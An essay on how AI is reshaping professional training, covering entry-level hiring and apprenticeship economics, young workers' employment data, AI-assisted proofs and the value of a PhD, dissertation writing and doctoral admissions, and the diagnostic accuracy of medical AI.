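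Suppose 8 of 10 novices work for the best experts, whose skill is 100, and 2 work for weaker ones, whose skill is 70. If novices reach the skill of the expert they work for, the next generation's average skill will be 94. If AI takes over some routine work, the best experts may need only 6 novices, and the other 2 find jobs with weaker experts. All 10 still have jobs and output rises immediately, but the next generation's average skill falls to 88. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are already taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

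In the same model, AI can also spread good practice faster. If a leading expert runs two projects with four novices on each, eight people learn from that expert. If AI cuts the number needed to three a project, only six do. But if AI also saves the expert enough supervision time to run a third project, nine do. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits the case where fewer novices learn from leading experts, perhaps because AI doesn't yet save experts much time, or because there is a limit to how many people anyone can supervise. The model assumes novices learn only from the expert they work for. If an AI assistant can pass on good habits, as it seemed to in the call centre, having a weaker mentor matters less.

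Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes a model by Garicano and his colleague Luis Rayo in which AI has two opposing effects on firms' incentive to train juniors. AI does basic work for almost nothing, so juniors have to know more before they are useful. It also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and firms more to gain from teaching them.

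In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times as much, training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make it collapse.

A simplified version of the argument shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything a junior produces during training, and she can leave at any time and earn whatever her knowledge is worth. To keep her, the firm has to teach her fast enough that waiting pays. If people value money less by a rate *r* for every year they wait, her output has to grow at the rate *r*. Each year of her work is then worth the same to the firm in today's money, namely her output at the start. Longer training gives the firm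 more such years, but she has to start from a lower level. For training that lasts *T* years, the firm's profit is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*rT*)

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. If *r* is 10 percent, the best training for the firm lasts ten years, and she starts at 1/*e*, or 37 percent, of a trained person's output.

If AI alone can do 25 percent of what a trained person does, the firm can train juniors as before. If AI can do 50 percent, a junior is useful only if she starts above that level, and training lasts about seven years. At 80 percent, it lasts just over two. A junior benefits from such a short apprenticeship, but the firm has less time to recover what it spends on recruiting and teaching her, so it may not offer one. If AI also doubled a trained person's output, the 50 percent that AI can do alone would become 25 percent, and the firm could train juniors as before.

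### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners comes from the records of ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to follow employment by age and occupation. Its August 2026 revision found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people their age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

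The 19 percent figure compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at 89. Part of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports from the same payroll data that in the year to April 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8 percent in highly exposed occupations and rose by 2 percent in the least exposed ones. Among exposed workers, it fell by 1.7 percent for those aged 31 to 34 and grew by 2 percent for those aged 35 to 40.

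Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it from young people leaving or losing their jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how an employer can gradually lose a whole entry-level cohort without dismissing anyone, by not refilling junior posts when people leave. It also cites French research by Palladino and colleagues, who found that employers were hiring fewer young people into highly exposed jobs and also ending fewer of their contracts.

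The losses also depend on the kind of knowledge an occupation uses. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same three researchers, reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. The model by Levy Yeyati and colleagues would predict this, since new graduates have read the textbooks but have had little time to practise. Employment also fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers. Base pay has hardly adjusted so far, which may be one reason pay data show such small changes in the value of a degree.

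The researchers describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of it opened before people used generative AI widely, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates still point the same way but depend more on what they hold constant and how.

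Critics have offered other explanations. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* blames the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses data on 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are also the ones where people started working from home after the pandemic. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who would have no colleagues working beside them.

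Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for remote work and exposure to interest rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so rates are a poor explanation for the latest losses, though they may account for some of the early ones. Remote work is harder to rule out, because offices that went remote have mostly kept some of it. Danish evidence also complicates the case that AI caused the losses. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2026 that young people's employment had declined there, but that firms adopting AI had mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff.

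### Why unemployment has barely moved

If firms have stopped hiring beginners, many more graduates would probably be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this increase in the household survey used to calculate official US unemployment rates. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

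In summer 2026 the unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It also hadn't risen significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. The official definition counts only people who have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in 2026 in occupations that people can do remotely, which fits the explanation Lambert and Schindler favour.

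This result is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because young graduates make up a small part of the survey and it could miss a modest rise. A longer comparison looks worse for graduates. *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) cites New York Federal Reserve figures in which 5.6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2 percent of all workers. Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly identical.

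*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, concludes that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, counting workers of all ages, than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), there are about 31.9 million of these jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

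More than half of the 1.5 million is growth that didn't happen, so the figure depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. RAISE US also has some stake in the subject. It is a nonprofit that companies and philanthropies fund to help Americans train for an economy with AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

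The payroll gap, the flat unemployment rate and the missing jobs can all be real because they measure different things. Suppose that of every 100 new graduates, 60 used to start in exposed office jobs, 33 in other jobs, and 7 were unemployed. Now 50 start in exposed jobs, 43 in other jobs, and 7 are unemployed. The unemployment rate hasn't changed, but the exposed occupations have a sixth fewer beginners. The 10 graduates who went elsewhere are missing from a chart of white-collar employment, though none of them was laid off.

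Where those 10 people went matters a great deal for training. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now manages a café has a job but isn't learning accounting. About four in ten recent graduates were working in jobs that don't usually require a degree in early 2026, according to McKinsey Quarterly. If AI were pushing graduates out of professional work, that share would be rising, but a single figure can't show a trend. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* is more reassuring. It found that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. It also notes that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI, and concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market.

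Entry-level jobs are becoming scarcer in some occupations, but they aren't disappearing. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. AI has probably caused part of the decline, since the losses are concentrated among beginners in the kinds of work that AI automates, but nobody has yet convincingly separated its effect from that of remote work.

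### Getting in without a degree

A shortage of first jobs hurts beginners with degrees, and it may hurt those without them more. Suppose a firm used to take on 10 trainees a year, 8 of them graduates and 2 self-taught, and now takes 8. If the manager prefers graduates and enough of them apply, no places are left for self-taught applicants. Graduates whom the leading firms no longer hire also apply to smaller firms, where self-taught applicants used to face less competition.

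If employers no longer need beginners for what they learned from textbooks, a degree should give applicants less of an advantage. That helps people without one only if firms hire them instead, and the payroll data suggest that firms are hiring fewer beginners overall in occupations exposed to AI. The data group workers by age and occupation, so they can't show whether self-taught people have lost more than graduates.

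Skill with AI may help some people without degrees get entry-level jobs. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a 2026 survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. Someone who has spent two years building things with AI can meet that requirement without a degree, though just listing AI skills on a CV may not impress recruiters for long.

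Segato suggests skipping the first job and starting a business instead. Some people will manage that and learn from customers, but they won't have a senior colleague who reads their work and points out the clause that would lose a lawsuit. The junior patent lawyers' results suggest that AI is not yet a reliable replacement. Motivation can get people to practise, but in many professions the most useful practice involves someone else's clients, equipment and money. Some graduates can still get that practice through a doctorate or a hospital training post, but people who relied on a job for their training have fewer options.

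### What firms and professions are trying

Some employers want beginners to start at a higher level. In *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*, Hale (2026) reports an executive's prediction that the bank's new recruits will manage AI from their first day. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes how such a career might work in call centres. A recruit would begin by handling calls, then take the difficult ones that AI passes on, judge the quality of AI's conversations, design those conversations, and finally supervise the operation. The recruit would still develop judgment, but mostly by practising on AI's output instead of customers' calls.

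That can work only if people can learn to correct work they have never done. Juniors in the patent trial got no better at correcting drafts on average, which gives some reason for doubt. Firms would also have to pay to redesign these careers, when they could instead hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* leaves open which they will choose.

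*The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes the more demanding proposal that firms give juniors some of their hardest tasks, without AI, and make them answerable for the results. Beginners used to learn on easy work and move up to hard work, but once AI does the easy work, only a firm's hardest tasks still turn people into experts. To train juniors this way, the firm has to accept worse work than a senior would have produced. In the invented example, this is the firm that keeps losing 30 a year. It gets its money back only if the people it trains stay, which brings back Becker's problem.

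*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggests that software companies could set aside protected work for juniors. Juniors would then move on to larger tasks, where they define the problem themselves and decide which senior colleagues to consult. This comes close to teaching what Segato calls agency. Employers would judge juniors less on their output and more on whether they notice gaps in their own knowledge and errors in AI's work. The paper cites nuclear power as a precedent. American rules require licensed operators to train regularly in simulators, since a plant that mostly runs itself gives them little practice at handling emergencies. Regulators could require this because a reactor accident harms the public. Most professions would have to adopt such rules voluntarily, because mistakes like a bad spreadsheet usually harm only the firm and its client.

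*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which 76 percent of firms planned more training for their staff, and information about automation raised that share by about 5 percentage points. But these are plans, and they concern people who already have jobs.

Kellogg Insight lists three ways to keep apprenticeships viable in the model by Garicano and Rayo. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for a longer period after they finish, though that takes a contract they can't easily escape. Universities could teach students enough to be worth more than AI on their first day of work, which is the option Rayo prefers. He would focus on general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output, which he thinks would give higher education a larger role. Governments could subsidise training through grants or loans. In the example, a grant of 30 a year for each trainee would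 bring the firm back to breaking even, and public money already pays for many doctoral places and hospital training posts.

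## What is AI doing to the PhD?

Public money funds doctoral places, so they depend less than junior jobs do on the trainee's routine work. But funders still need a reason to pay, and students need a reason to give up years of better wages. The traditional reason is that a PhD certifies an ability to do original research. To earn one, a student writes a dissertation that adds something new to a field, then defends it before professors who know the subject.

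AI systems now produce original results too, and some from autumn 2026 go far beyond what any examiner would ask of a student. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving a huge family of problems that experts think no fast program can solve. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

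Twelve days later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof that a computer can check followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge gave a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when no outside force pushes the fluid, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity* (2026).

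Supervisors look for a doctoral problem that is hard enough to count as new and easy enough for a beginner to finish in a few years. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI can probably now solve many such problems in hours, so a finished theorem is weaker evidence of the student's ability. In laboratory sciences, AI can suggest the experiment and analyse the data, but the student still has to make the experiment work.

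### Amateurs with open problems

If AI can produce original research, people without doctorates should be able to use it to do the same, and in mathematics a few have. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Amateurs have been using chatbots to work through the list since late 2025.

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, had the best-known success. Joseph Howlett reported in Scientific American in April 2026 that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem from the 1960s about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, and the model returned a proof. Price said he hadn't known what the problem was when he tried it.

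Price showed the answer to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and it soon reached experts. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked on the same question, found the raw proof badly written and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Tao thought everyone who had tried the problem before had made the same wrong first move.

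This accepted contribution to mathematics started with someone who had no credential. It partly fits Segato's picture, because Price tried the problem without being asked. But he neither came up with the idea for the proof nor checked it, and anyone with the same subscription and a free evening could have done what he did. The people who established that the proof was right and explained why it was interesting had doctorates.

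Amateurs made discoveries before AI. In 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, found a shape that mathematicians had sought for decades, one that can cover an endless floor but never in a repeating pattern. Three people with doctorates helped him prove that it works. Smith found the shape by playing with cut-out tiles, so his discovery, unlike Price's, depended on his own eye for patterns.

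Lean can check each step of a proof without an expert, but it doesn't check whether the result is new, and a dissertation is supposed to be original as well as correct. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that he had listed them that way only because he didn't know of the published papers in which GPT-5 found the solutions, so the model had done a useful literature search rather than original research.

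Mathematics is unusually open to outsiders because it needs little equipment, its problems are public, and a few famous experts have been willing to read amateurs' proofs for free. But as with self-taught founders, nobody knows how many people have sent mathematicians a chatbot's proof that turned out to be wrong.

Experts' time is limited, so the sites where researchers publish have started to ration it. arXiv is the main site where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before peer review. Until January 2026, a newcomer with a university email address could usually post a first paper freely, while an outsider needed an established author to vouch for them. Now most newcomers at universities also need someone to vouch for them, unless they have already co-authored a paper on arXiv. A few months before that change, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting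 review articles and opinion papers that had not passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write.

In January, a university address stopped being enough, though the rule for outsiders didn't get stricter. This puts a first-year doctoral student in much the same position as Price, except that the student has a supervisor who can vouch for them, while Price would have to find a stranger.

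### What a published paper still proves

Three good papers used to be strong evidence of a student's ability, whichever university they attended. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who used language models posted about 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60 percent more on SSRN, which covers mostly social science. The team thinks the models had helped mainly with writing up to that point. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because people who adopt new tools early may also be speeding up for other reasons.

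Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex, polished writing had become an unreliable sign of a good paper, much as tailored proposals stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com. Newer models can produce research results as well as write them up, which is a much bigger problem for anyone who judges researchers by their publications.

Theoretical computer scientists have reacted fastest to AI. A paper at STOC, one of their leading conferences, counts for about as much as an article in a top journal does in other fields. STOC received around 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, it limits each author to five submissions, makes all submissions public under their authors' names, and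 requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

Despite the limit of five submissions per author, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. The limit does make authors choose, since someone with a dozen AI-assisted proofs has to decide which five to stand behind. Submissions are public, so a wrong proof stays attached to its author's name, which gives authors another reason to choose carefully. The video shows whether an author can explain the argument, but it is a weaker test than a thesis defence because the author can rehearse a script that AI wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question.

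According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty wants similar changes in hiring. They urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off date suggests that these professors still trust a long list of papers from before then, but not a long list from afterward.

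If this advice spreads, candidates will gain less from having ten papers and more from being able to answer hard questions about three. A PhD is good preparation for that, and a supervisor can say which ideas were the student's own. So AI may reduce the value of a publication record, which people without a PhD can also build, more than it reduces the value of the degree. Committees could test the understanding of people without doctorates in the same way, but only if they invite them, and they need some other evidence to decide whom to invite.

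### Dissertations that AI helped to write

The degree keeps this advantage only if students do the thinking themselves. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, studied the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. They covered nearly all graduates in these fields, except in engineering, where they covered about 85 percent. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and checked a sample of complete dissertations to confirm that those with AI-written abstracts usually contain AI writing elsewhere too.

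*使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Nature, gives the share of abstracts written at least partly by AI as 1.7 percent in 2023, 18.8 percent in 2025 and 29.4 percent in the first five months of 2026. The reported study found no AI writing before 2023. In mathematics and computer science, the 2026 figure is 36 percent. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about nine in ten of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written. Ison's *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025* puts AI use in STEM dissertations at 18.3 percent in 2024–25, close to 李's figure for 2025, and at 12.8 percent in the humanities.

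Detection programs sometimes flag human-written text. The older dissertations are a good test of this, because nobody could have used ChatGPT for a thesis filed in 2019. Pangram flagged almost none of them, so false positives probably explain little of the 29 percent. The company gave the researchers free credits and a discount, but it couldn't easily have changed that result.

Students in lower-ranked programmes used AI writing more, as did students from non-English-speaking countries, some of whom may have used AI mainly to edit their English. Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI, and Gross and colleagues found few universities with an AI policy that explicitly covers dissertation research. Their own paper discloses that Claude Fable 5.1 drafted parts of the discussion of their findings, which they then heavily revised.

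They also used LinkedIn profiles to find out where graduates went. Within the same programme and year, people with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to enter academic research and more likely to enter industry. The pattern was strongest among students of American origin. 李 reports that among those who had been undergraduates in the United States, AI users were 17 percent less likely to go into academia and 16 percent more likely to go into industry.

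Gross and colleagues worry that AI is replacing some of the work through which students become experts. They point out that researchers have to state an idea precisely when they write, and often discover then that it doesn't hold together. A student who hands the writing to AI may never find the flaw. This is plausible, and it resembles what happened to the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot. But the career figures can't show it, and Gross acknowledges that students bound for industry may use AI more because they don't expect anyone there to judge them by their thesis.

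An invented example shows how little that would take. Suppose a programme has 100 students, 50 who want academic careers and 50 who want to work in industry, and all of them get what they want. If 13 of the academic group and 17 of the industry group let AI write their dissertations, 30 of the 100 are AI users, about the share in the 2026 data.

| | Used AI | Didn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted academia and got it | 13 | 37 |
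| Wanted industry and got it | 17 | 33 |
| Share in academia | 43 percent | 53 percent |

In this example, AI users are 18 percent less likely to be in academia, almost exactly the measured gap, even though AI has changed nobody's skills or career. The gap arises only because 34 percent of one group use AI, compared with 26 percent of the other. Comparing students within the same programme and year removes differences between programmes and between good and bad years for academic jobs, but not differences in the careers those students want.

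Differences in ability could also explain the result, since students who were already struggling may have both turned to AI for help and had a harder time getting academic jobs. Industry also pays more, so moving there is weak evidence of poor training. A better test would look at graduates' later research, or examine them without AI, as Autor and colleagues did with the patent lawyers. The earliest heavy users finished only about three years ago, so it is too early to judge their later research.

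### Fewer places, mostly for other reasons

American universities are admitting fewer doctoral students, but this alone doesn't show that AI has made them less useful. Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* reports that 55 leading research universities accepted 15 percent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second substantial drop in a row. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from NCSES, the statistical centre of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), shows that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell 9.9 percent in 2025. The total number of doctoral students still rose by 0.9 percent because students who started earlier were still enrolled.

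NCSES also gives figures by citizenship going back to 2017, and 周 (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, has those for 2025.

| New full-time doctoral students | Temporary visa holders | US citizens and permanent residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19,348 | 27,177 | 46,525 |
| 2020 | 13,429 | 27,744 | 41,173 |
| 2023 | 23,204 | 27,049 | 50,253 |
| 2024 | 23,756 | about 27,600 | about 51,300 |
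| 2025 | 19,915 | 26,349 | 46,264 |

The number of students on temporary visas dropped by 16.2 percent in 2025, which accounted for about three quarters of the total decline. The number of Americans and permanent residents fell by 4.4 percent, to the lowest level since at least 2017. The total is back to about its 2019 level, after foreign students had pushed it up for several years.

Miller and Smith blame federal policy for reduced PhD admissions. Supervisors' research grants usually fund American doctoral students in the sciences, and universities commit to five or six years of support when they admit a student. Since early 2025, federal agencies have cancelled grants, slowed new awards and faced proposals for drastic budget cuts. Some universities now let departments admit only the students they already have money for. Others have no places left because students who lost their grants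 partway through are taking longer to finish and using funds that would have gone to newcomers.

Both writers work for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which lobbies for research funding, so they would be likely to blame funding anyway. But other evidence supports them. *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, awarded nearly 12 percent fewer grants in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before Donald Trump took office. In AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025), more than half of the physics programmes that had planned a smaller intake named lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason. The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) asked 50 neuroscience programme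 directors about their difficulties, and finding laboratories for incoming students was among their biggest concerns.

Katy Smith writes in *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* that the University of Arizona put its own money into doctoral places and kept admissions steady for autumn 2026 while other universities cut theirs. Arizona's students have the same AI as students elsewhere, so if universities were admitting fewer people because AI had made doctoral students unnecessary, the extra money wouldn't have made much difference.

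Application numbers support the same conclusion. If students thought AI had made doctorates pointless, fewer would apply, but applications from Americans to the AAU's universities rose by 3 percent, while those from abroad fell by 21 percent. Both groups have read the same news about AI, and the main difference between them is that students from abroad need visas. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that international graduate enrolment of all kinds fell by 15 percent in autumn 2026. AIP also found that physics and astronomy departments had far fewer foreign applicants, while domestic recruitment was fairly stable.

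This argument has two weaknesses. A poor job market for new graduates tends to send people back to university, so Americans might be applying despite doubts about the degree. And people who started in autumn 2026 applied in late 2025 or early 2026, before the Unique Games and local smoothing proofs. The first applicants who have seen those results are applying now.

Pauses in particular programmes have attracted more attention than the totals. Brown University stopped admissions for 2026–27 in at least six departments while it looked for budget cuts, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *PhD admissions paused in at least six humanities social science departments* (2025). These included Classics, Italian Studies, and Egyptology and Assyriology, fields where AI's progress in proving theorems has little bearing.

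Dartmouth College's pause in mathematics PhD admissions looks more like a response to AI, because it came in November 2026, weeks after the big proofs. The official reason, according to 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), a Chinese news report, is that Dartmouth is reviewing its mathematics department and reconsidering how to spend money on graduate education. It won't admit a doctoral class for 2027–28 or read the applications it has already received. Current students keep their funding, but Dartmouth hasn't said when admissions will resume, and the head of the department doesn't expect a reversal.

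AI isn't part of the official reason. An unnamed Dartmouth mathematics professor mentions it in the same report, but he puts falling federal support for theoretical research and the administration's changed priorities first. He says AI may soon produce some breakthroughs faster than people can understand or check them. He sees this as a serious challenge to a degree built around students proving things on their own. He estimates that each doctorate costs Dartmouth at least $500,000 over five years, though it isn't clear what he includes.

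Dartmouth is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending (D'Agostino, 2026, *It Is a Small Math Program*). The professor estimates that skipping one class of about eight students would save about $4 million over five years. That is a small part of $50 million, so the pause probably reflects what administrators want to pay for as much as how much money they have. The professor says their priorities include AI and its uses in other subjects. AI may therefore have hurt Dartmouth's mathematics doctorate mainly because administrators would rather fund AI.

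George Washington University also paused its mathematics doctorate and four others for 2026–27 to make sure it could pay its existing students. Its mathematics department has announced funded places for autumn 2027.

### Is a doctorate still worth starting?

Phillip Isola runs an AI laboratory at MIT, where his students see AI overtake their methods before they can publish them. He answers ten of their worries in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026). Tarifi's advice rests on the fear that AI will have solved a field's problems by the time a student graduates. Isola replies that a doctoral student's job is to look for the edge of what people know, and that the student can move when the edge does. He also argues that next year's better AI may depend on this year's research.

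That is a good answer to the worry that a topic will go out of date, because a student who started a thesis on one kind of language model in 2022 could switch to another in a month. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a skill will go out of date, because the student can't get back the years spent learning to do what an AI now does for a few dollars.

Isola replies to that second worry that he thinks becoming an expert will still take nearly as many hours as before, because the human brain limits how fast people learn and AI can speed this up only somewhat. He expects society to want people who deeply understand each piece of a problem even if machines become smarter than they are, and perhaps especially then. Chu similarly argues that if nobody trains to the edge of knowledge, the humans who are supposed to supervise AI will fall increasingly far behind it. They will still approve its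 decisions, but they won't be able to tell when it is wrong, and people will lose their say in where research goes.

Price's proof supports Isola and Chu's argument, since a chatbot's answer had to be turned into mathematics that others could use, but that took only two people, Lichtman and Tao. Isola and Chu show that the world needs some experts who can check AI, but it may not need as many as universities now train, or pay them well. When independent experts catch a dangerous mistake, everyone benefits, including people who didn't pay for their training, and markets usually supply too little of anything with such widely shared benefits. Chu predicts that governments and companies will value trustworthy experts highly, and he may be right, but the doctorate could also become more useful to society while the people who hold it earn less.

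The argument also assumes that doctoral training still produces people with independent judgment. If a growing share of students have AI write their dissertations, some may graduate without that judgment, and employers can't tell which ones. Universities could respond by changing what they examine. In September 2026, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss the future of the mathematics doctorate (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). D’Agostino writes that their report recommends training students to explain their work to other mathematicians and to the public, and making this an official degree requirement.

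She thinks Dartmouth already did this well. During her doctorate there, students spent a whole term learning how people learn mathematics and then taught their own courses. Most departments treat teaching as a way to staff large introductory classes cheaply. A degree that seriously tested students' ability to explain would be harder to earn by handing work to AI, and it would suit a world with plenty of proofs but few people who understand them.

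Money matters more to most students than either essay suggests. In 2025 the median American with a doctorate earned $729 a week more than the median American with only a bachelor's degree, or about $38,000 a year. A student who lives on a $40,000 stipend for six years, instead of earning the bachelor's median of about $82,000, gives up about $250,000 in pay. At the current gap, it takes nearly seven years of work after graduation to earn that back. If AI halves the gap, it takes about 13 years. If the gap disappears by graduation, as Tarifi's forecast would suggest, the student never earns it back.

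These numbers are rough. A 22-year-old earns less than the median, so the true cost is lower, and people who finish doctorates would probably have earned more than average anyway, so the true gain is lower too. But a student who starts a PhD is still betting on the size of the pay gap in the 2030s and 2040s. Isola's answer about money is that someone with a PhD in AI is in about as good a position as anyone to adapt. That may well be true, but it is less plausible for a PhD in Classics.

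Isola and Tarifi agree more than they seem to about who should do a PhD. Isola's last reason for doing one is "for the love of the game", which he calls sufficient. Tarifi makes an exception for people who are obsessed with their field. They disagree about students who like research well enough and want a good career. For those students, the decision depends heavily on the field. Someone who wants to work on cells or new materials can't easily get access to a laboratory without doing a PhD. A mathematician or programmer can more easily try research first, with an AI and a list of open problems, and find out whether a year of it is enough. In the United States, doctoral students can also often leave with a master's degree after about two years, so starting a PhD is a much smaller commitment than finishing one.

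## What is AI doing to the medical degree?

The law requires a licence to treat patients, but not to work on an open problem in mathematics. To get a licence, a doctor needs medical knowledge and years of supervised practice, and the licence makes the doctor answerable when treatment goes wrong. AI has made the most progress on the knowledge. It can also do some of the skilled work, such as reading scans, and since January 2026 Utah has been testing whether to let companies use it for a small part of the work that the law reserves for licence holders.

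### What AI knows and what patients get from it

AI models have passed medical licensing exams since 2023, and the best now answer almost every question correctly. Diagnosing difficult cases is a better test. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of such cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those with only their usual reference sources scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Peter Brodeur and colleagues later compared one of OpenAI's o1 models with two senior doctors on the records of fewer than 80 emergency patients in Boston. Using only what the hospital knew when a patient arrived, the model named the right diagnosis, or something very close, about two thirds of the time, compared with about half the time for the doctors.

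In June 2025 Microsoft tested an AI system on 304 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask for each piece of the patient's history and order each test, as a doctor would. Its most accurate version diagnosed 85.5 percent of the cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent. The comparison favors the AI, because Microsoft didn't let the doctors look anything up or call a colleague. But these models are at least a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

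Doctors who use AI don't automatically become as accurate as the AI. The doctors in Goh's study gained little from GPT-4, partly because many stuck to their own first opinion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) that language models make doctors more accurate overall but also lead them to trust some wrong answers.

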